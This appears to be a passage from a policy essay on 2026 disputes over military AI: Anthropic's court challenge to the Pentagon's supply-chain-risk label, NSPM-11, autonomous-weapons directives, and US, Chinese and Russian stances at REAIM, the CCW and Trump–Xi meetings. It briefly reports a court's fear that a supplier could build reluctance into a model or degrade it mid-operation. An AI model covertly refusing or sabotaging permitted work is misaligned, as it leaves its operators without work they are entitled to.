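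The Pentagon did better in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing the risk of managing military purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, a lawyer for Anthropic argued that the department could simply decline to buy a model it disliked, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from performing national security work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

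The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). As of November 20 the court had not decided whether to rehear it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

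The two rulings rest on different laws and stress different dangers. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. The evidence in California contradicted this. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and its restrictions exist only in the contract. Katsas was concerned with how the company might design Claude, since it trains each new model and could build a reluctance into it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every model before use, but testers can miss problems. The 30-day rule increases this risk because a department that constantly replaces its models has to trust its suppliers each time.

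### Why a supplier's limit is not a treaty

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defended the Pentagon's position without relying on the argument about sabotage. He argued that a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", and that people accountable to voters should set the terms of war.

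This is a good argument against letting a company decide but not against a treaty, which the president would negotiate and the Senate would have to approve. A treaty can also change what is lawful, so the Pentagon could accept one and keep the "any lawful use" clause in every contract.

Anthropic's restrictions also placed no limits on China, whereas a treaty would bind both China and the United States. The restrictions covered only how the Pentagon could use the company's models. Anthropic was willing to sell the models, so the dispute did not show how the department would react to a limit on their capability.

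Some of the evidence does apply to a training ceiling with foreign inspectors. The Pentagon had used Claude under both restrictions without treating them as a security risk, so losing those uses cannot have been the whole problem. Hegseth objected to anyone outside the chain of command having a say, and foreign inspectors would be further outside it than any American company. The Pentagon might also resist a training ceiling more strongly than a company's restrictions, because it could not escape the ceiling by changing suppliers.

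It is less clear why the response was so severe. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance". If so, the designation reflects the administration's anger at a critic more than the needs of the armed forces. Michael gave a more practical reason, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander would have good reason to reject that arrangement, though Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

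### NSPM-11 and the overdue directive

On June 5 Trump extended the demand for control to all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires them to use contracts or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. They can make exceptions for up to a year at a time.

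The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* described the rule as a ban on vendors "pulling the plug". According to the facts established in California, Anthropic had no way to shut off a model already in use. The rule would matter more for a company that runs a model on its own servers and can cut off access.

The memorandum's rule does not mention treaties, and a president could follow it while letting inspectors count chips to check compliance with one. It would be much harder to reconcile the rule with chips that a foreign government or international body could switch off after a violation, because an adversary might then be able to disable an American military system.

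Its aims leave less room for limits. Trump wanted the United States to maintain "technical overmatch", meaning technology that opponents cannot match. He also promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". These aims match the preference for racing alone in the game above.

The memorandum gives alignment more weight than Hegseth's strategy did. It requires AI for national security to be reliable, steerable and controllable, and it requires agencies to prioritize research on all three qualities. Steerability, defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, is close to what researchers call alignment. But agencies must also make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", and standard methods for testing those models were not due until early October, four months after the signing. The memorandum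 does not specify what an agency should do when a model is ready before the testing methods are.

Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on September 3, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text apparently remains in force. The Pentagon had rewritten the directive only once in its first 13 years. Annual reviews could keep it up to date with the technology, but officials could also use them to loosen it every year, which they could not do alone if the limits were in a treaty.

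Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons need an update, because the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what counts as one. American diplomats had avoided settling on a definition in Geneva, and their own department now has the same problem.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive itself allows weapons that choose their own targets. If the official described actual practice, the Pentagon would lose little by accepting a rule requiring a human operator.

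### Objections at home

The order to revise the directive worried some members of Congress. On June 12 Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks a rapid update could pose to American troops and their allies. He argued on military grounds that a weapon that behaves unpredictably can kill the soldiers beside it. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce those risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgment over the use of force.

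Outsiders can hardly tell how much protection a looser directive would remove. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the senior review or which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Officials may have approved every weapon without restraining anyone, or the review may have had a large effect that the public can't see, by leading engineers to drop bad designs before asking for approval.

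Some senators wanted to put limits into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the panel's approval in July. That approval does not make the rules law. If they became law, they would constrain the Pentagon more than its own directive does, because Hegseth's new board can waive only requirements that are not in statute.

Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also opposed the administration in the Anthropic case, filing a brief in support of the company. Former national security officials and Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, did the same. AFPI filed the only outside brief for the government. The former officials and officers no longer hold those posts, and opposing the blacklisting of a company does not mean supporting a cap on AI capability. Still, their briefs show that some people who have run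 the military do not share Hegseth's view of suppliers.

NSPM-11 also orders the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness, including foreign AI policies. Evidence that China was building models as fast as it could would make Hegseth's hurry look more justified. But if the intelligence showed that China was mostly spreading existing models through its economy and army, a cap on training would constrain Beijing less than American officials assume, and Beijing might be more willing to accept one.

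## The 2026 negotiations: what was refused, what was accepted, and what it suggests

Less than a month after Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, American officials went to A Coruña, Spain, for a summit on using it responsibly in war. Over the rest of 2026 the United States, China and Russia had several more chances to accept or refuse rules on military AI. None of these rules would have capped what a model can do, so the three countries' responses are only indirect evidence of how they would respond to a cap. But some of the rules were so mild that the reasons officials usually give do not always explain why a country would refuse them.

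### A declaration in Spain that bound nobody

The summit, held on February 4 and 5, was the third in the REAIM series. Its 20-point declaration covered human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Although the declaration was not binding, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign.

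This was a change for Washington. Hiebert notes in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an essay for the Canadian think tank CIGI, that the United States had signed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. China had endorsed the joint statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but declined to sign in Seoul. Hiebert also counts Russia among the states that refused in 2026.

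The declaration's contents do not easily explain the American refusal, because they resemble the State Department's own 2023 declaration. Officials from several countries pointed instead to uncertainty about transatlantic alliances and a wish to protect their national advantage. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible use but fear falling behind Russia and China. But the declaration is non-binding, so signing it takes no capability away from anyone, and the Netherlands signed it.

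China sent Li Chijiang, deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department. According to the ministry's account of his speech, reported in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li asked all countries to keep weapons under human control, obey humanitarian law and abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage". He also said China would continue making its forces more intelligent, stay out of an AI arms race and be open about its policy. Most of this was compatible with the declaration, and the ministry's account does not explain why China declined to join.

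Jin Liang, a reporter for the Party newspaper Beijing Daily, thought that China objected to the vagueness of "responsible use" and feared that the rules would lock in the advantage of the states that moved first. Jin wrote that China was also catching up quickly and needed room for its own research, development and deployment. Jin suggested that the United States wanted to keep its lead and to write rules with allies instead of with China. Both countries also knew that rules on military AI were very hard to verify and that a rival might break them.

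These are a journalist's inferences, and the point about verification does not fit the case well, because a country that broke a non-binding declaration would face no penalty and its rivals had little to gain by catching it. Jin also reported that both countries considered the declaration too weak to matter much, but a government with that complaint could have signed and asked for more. The remark about room for development is more interesting because it implies that even a loose statement of principles is the start of a constraint on what China may build. A training cap would be a far tighter constraint.

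The United States had already changed how it voted on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, 78/241, by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against it and China abstained. When the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a new resolution in November 2025, the United States had a new administration and joined Russia in voting no. Neither resolution required anyone to give up a weapon, and the law of war had not changed between the two votes.

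### Fifteen hours in September

In early September, diplomats in an expert group of the CCW, which has 128 member states, met in Geneva to finish a non-binding draft that could lead to negotiations on autonomous weapons. The group's three-year mandate was about to end. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that most countries at the meeting supported the draft but that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions.

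A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the United States had hardened its position over the previous six months. It wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty because it considered the existing law of war sufficient. Russia, India and Turkey agreed. The United States had also formally asked at least six countries to support its position on the draft. One diplomat took this as a sign that it wanted the talks to produce a result.

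NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarizes a later Washington Post account of how the draft changed, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. In that account, American and Russian diplomats worked on the text for about 15 hours. Behind closed doors and with the cameras off, they removed requirements that the weapons behave in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users take ethics into account, and that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Each of the two governments had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations could hardly follow the changes. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the American team included Pentagon representatives, so in this case the defense establishment took part directly.

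The State Department and Russia's foreign ministry did not answer the Post's questions. Le Poidevin's report, published before the talks ended, independently supports the main point that both governments wanted deletions. It is less certain which government asked for which deletion.

Some of the deleted language resembled rules the United States already had. Tan's Xinhua report, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), cites the Post's observation that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains several similar provisions. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 also requires AI for national security to be reliable. If American diplomats helped remove a reference to reliability from an international text just after their president had made it compulsory at home, they are unlikely to have objected to reliability itself.

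The clause on checking targets, by contrast, would have come close to banning the weapons that the United States had defended in Geneva since 2014. The directive allows some weapons to select and attack targets without further human action, and no person could check all of those targets before the weapon struck. If the Pentagon plans to loosen the directive in the rewrite that Trump ordered, the Geneva deletions may also show where it wants more freedom.

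Russia's attitude is clearer. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who said in a 2023 UN debate that many delegations prioritized human control, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different".

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Two months later, the members of the CCW held a review conference, which could decide to start treaty negotiations. On the first day, November 16, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that both countries looked set to resist them. Russia blocked the agenda that day.

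*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of the closed sessions. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International and supports a treaty, so his judgments should be read with more caution than the sequence of drafts he reports. At the start of the week, a clear majority of states favored negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted it within a year, but very little of the proposal remained by Saturday morning.

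| Time | Wording on the table | What it would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" | Possibly no negotiation at all |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | A treaty with few new rules |
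| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | A text that might bind states in part |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Bans on the agenda, legal force undecided |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Content and legal force both undecided |

Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. The claim may have been true, or it may have been a way to avoid arguing about the text. It does not show whether the defense ministry or the foreign ministry had withheld the instructions.

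The word "elaborate" does not on its own commit the CCW to a treaty. The CCW's decision names only an "instrument", which could be a treaty or a set of suggestions, and any member can block it. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a UN resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted five years later, but that resolution specified a convention from the start.

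The negotiations gave countries two years to propose rules that might be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Negotiators told NPR that this was better than nothing. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. That seems right for Russia. According to the article, Russia rejected "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the last hours, while other states gave way. It is less clear for the United States, which had asked for guidelines and got an open question, though that is better for it than a treaty mandate.

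Løvold does not mention China, and Le Poidevin does not list it among the supporters of the American position in September. China has favored some kind of ban on using fully autonomous weapons since 2018, although its definition covers very few of them, so it could probably have accepted the words "prohibitions and restrictions". It may have supported them in the closed sessions, or it may have kept quiet while Russia and the United States took the blame for an outcome that suited it. Xinhua did give the blame some publicity. Tan's report describes the American and Russian deletions in detail but gives no Chinese position on them.

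### What Trump and Xi agreed

While diplomats were arguing in Geneva, Trump and Xi appeared to settle one of the disputed points between themselves. AI had become more prominent at each of their meetings in 2026. In Beijing in May they barely discussed it. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that China afterwards announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date, and that the United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS wrote. In July Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said China was willing to carry out what the two leaders had agreed on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

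By September the United States and China were ready to set up their channel for AI incidents. In China's account of the Washington meeting, Xi proposed that the two countries continue the dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). China's foreign ministry said afterwards that it respected the American term "super intelligence", Xinhua reported.

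Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, in southern China. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip and said the contest for AI supremacy would not affect it. "There's nothing to do with competition", he said of the promise that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

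Bessent described the understanding in two ways. One version covers "any military decisions", which would include a drone's choice of a truck to attack, while the other covers only major operations. If a general approves a campaign and AI then selects a thousand targets, a human has been involved in a major operation even if nobody has looked at the targets. "Involved" is also weaker than "decides". A government could keep the narrower promise and still use every weapon that the September draft would have affected.

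China published a more general version. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The account does not mention military decisions. In it, Trump lists super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a subject for closer cooperation. Bessent may have revealed a private understanding, or he may have turned a general principle into a military commitment. Either way, Xi would have given up little, because Chinese diplomats had been asking for human control of weapons for years.

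Trump's remarks were vaguer than Bessent's. He said he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). At a press conference in Washington on November 20, he celebrated a joint statement with Xi and Putin on preventing nuclear conflict. Xinhua's short report of that event, *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026), does not mention AI.

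Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out at the end of November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding provides no way to check compliance. Checking would be difficult anyway, because an outside observer of a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program ordered it. The nuclear weapons pledge that Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024 has the same weakness.

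Russia was not part of the AI understanding, though Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the same day. Putin said the three leaders' joint declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

Bessent's comment about competition is unusually direct evidence of how an American official separates a rule on use from a limit on development. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That Monday, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Washington could accept the rule on use because, as Bessent presented it, the rule did not affect the AI race, whereas a training cap inevitably would.

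### Testing the reasons against the record

Officials say they refuse limits because they fear falling behind, distrust their rivals, consider existing law sufficient, or regard AI as the basis of future war or of national power. Analysts also infer motives that officials do not mention, such as money, secrecy and a wish to keep control. Officials' conduct helps to distinguish between these reasons only where different reasons would have led them to act differently.

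A government's refusal of a weak rule often reveals more about its motives than its refusal of a strong one. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose an analyst considers two motives equally likely: distrust of rivals and a wish for a free hand. A government with either motive would refuse a binding treaty without inspections about nine times in ten, so its refusal wouldn't help the analyst tell which motive it had. Now suppose the government also refuses a non-binding declaration, which the analyst might expect three times in ten from a merely distrustful government and six times in ten from one that wants a free hand. The second motive is then twice as likely as the first. For this reason, the summit in Spain is more useful evidence than its modest declaration suggests.

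| Reason | Conduct it predicts | Record in 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of falling behind | Refuse to stop alone, but consider equal limits | Nobody formally offered an equal cap | Cannot decide |
| Distrust of rivals | Welcome work on verification; avoid promises nobody can check | Trump and Xi reached an understanding nobody can check | Weak |
| Existing law is enough | Accept a text that restates the law | Russia resisted one that mostly did | Weak for Russia, mixed for the US |
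| AI will decide future wars | Protect development; accept some use rules | China promised more military AI and human control of it | Good for China, but other reasons predict the same |
| AI is a foundation of national power | Refuse equality and restrict rivals | New US chip curbs in the week of the Shenzhen meeting | Good for the US; cannot decide for China and Russia |
| Budgets and new commands | Resist more as the money grows | US resistance grew, but so did much else | Cannot decide |
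| Contractors' interests | Follow the suppliers' wishes | The Pentagon blacklisted a supplier that wanted limits | Weak |
| Freedom from outside control | Keep a rule at home and refuse it abroad | US diplomats helped cut words that US rules contain | Good, with exceptions |
| Secrecy | Refuse inspection; accept rules without it | The US and China refused a declaration without inspection | Weak here; a cap would test it |
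| Reliance on AI already used in war | Protect the uses already in service | The US and Russia cut target checks; Ukraine signed in Spain | Cannot decide |

The wish to be free of outside control explains more of what governments did in 2026 than any other reason. It explains why the American government demands reliable AI at home but helps to delete the word "reliable" in negotiations abroad, and why the Russian government accepts human control as long as each state chooses how to exercise it. It also fits China's request that each country set its own measures. It would also explain the preference for an unwritten understanding in Shenzhen over a draft in Geneva, because no court or committee can interpret a conversation between two presidents.

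But almost any refusal of an international rule is a refusal of outside control, so citing that reason may only restate the refusal. Governments also accept outside control when they want something in return. The United States and Russia let inspectors count each other's warheads under New START, and China admits chemical weapons inspectors to ordinary factories. The Pentagon may also have accepted a limit during its dispute with its AI suppliers. On the day it blacklisted Anthropic, it made a deal with OpenAI. According to an OpenAI executive quoted by Hiebert, the deal confines the company's models to the cloud and so keeps them from being built directly into weapons. If that description is accurate, the Pentagon will accept a supplier's limit when the supplier presents it as a technical arrangement rather than a right to refuse.

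The argument that existing law is enough does not explain Russia's objections in November well. By Friday afternoon, the Geneva draft mostly proposed to specify and codify the law that Russia says it already follows, with new rules only "where appropriate". A government that was satisfied with the law and worried about additions could have accepted that with a few reservations, but Russia kept objecting until the draft promised nothing definite. The United States had said it preferred guidelines, but it had declined to sign a set of them in February, though it may have objected to those particular guidelines or to the other signatories.

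A distrustful government should avoid promises that nobody can check, at least where breaking them would bring a large advantage, and it should support work on verification, which could eventually make better promises possible. The Shenzhen understanding goes against the first prediction only slightly, because neither country planned to launch major operations without people, so neither had much to fear from cheating. The second prediction is a harder test. Reports of the Geneva talks describe American and Russian efforts to remove obligations, and none mentions a proposal from either government for checking those that remained. Russia's June paper to the UN objected to "arbitrary international oversight". A government might still do serious verification work secretly in its weapons laboratories, and the negotiating record would not show it.

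The 2026 proposals did not include inspections, which a defense ministry could refuse in order to protect secrets. Promising to train operators or to consider ethics exposes no military secret. The rule that people check AI-selected targets is a less certain case, because a government accused of breaking it might have to defend itself by revealing how it chooses targets. Secrecy would matter far more with a training cap, since foreigners would need to know where a country's chips are.

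The timing of the September deletions makes reliance on AI in war look like a plausible motive. According to the Post, American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Six months later, American diplomats helped remove a rule that people must check such targets. The Post's account does not show whether anyone checked the targets in Iran.

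A requirement to check targets would have added work, but perhaps not very much. If each check took 20 minutes, 1,000 targets would need about 333 hours of work, or 14 people on duty throughout the day. If each took four hours, because a lawyer and an intelligence analyst had to study the surroundings, about 167 people would be needed. American forces could find 14 people easily and 167 with some effort. A ministry that refused the rule only to protect its operations would therefore be protecting their speed, which Hegseth asks for in his strategy, more than its ability to fight at all.

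Comparing countries gives this explanation less support. Ukraine signed the declaration in Spain, though it depends on AI in combat at least as visibly as the United States does. China did not sign, and it has not fought a war with AI. Reliance on AI in war is evidently neither necessary for a refusal nor enough to cause one, although Ukraine also needs the goodwill of the European states that signed. And an army that only wanted to keep its current models could accept a training cap more easily than a ban on AI targeting.

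Money is the hardest motive to test. Offices and commands built around a technology tend to defend it, so resistance to limits should grow with their budgets. But the United States was already resisting a ban on autonomous weapons in May 2014, six months before Hagel announced the Third Offset. Its position hardened after 2024, when budgets, the technology and the presidency all changed within a short time, and the record doesn't show how much each change contributed.

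In the best-documented case of 2026, the Pentagon punished Anthropic, one of its suppliers, for wanting to keep limits. Hiebert cites Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University, who warned that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line would start a race to the bottom among suppliers. Contractors could in theory also push a ministry to refuse limits that would hurt their sales. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic encouraged defense start-ups that want to put AI directly into weapons, and such companies may well lobby against limits in private. The state owns many of the large arms producers in China and Russia, so their interests are hard to tell apart from the government's.

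The table does not show whether the three governments refuse limits because they might fall behind or because they want to be ahead, which is the most important question for a cap. Bessent's insistence on an American lead suggests that Washington wants to be ahead. For China, the nearest evidence is its position on nuclear weapons. Beijing has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing them, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It could make the same argument about AI while American models are better. The parallel is imperfect because China fears that nuclear talks would lock in its inferiority, whereas a high enough ceiling on AI could favor it.

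Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Either could propose that engineers from both countries study how to verify a training cap, without promising to adopt one. Neither country would have to give up any capability for the study. A government that objects to limits mainly out of distrust would have little reason to turn it down, but one that wants to stay ahead might worry that the study would lead to a cap.
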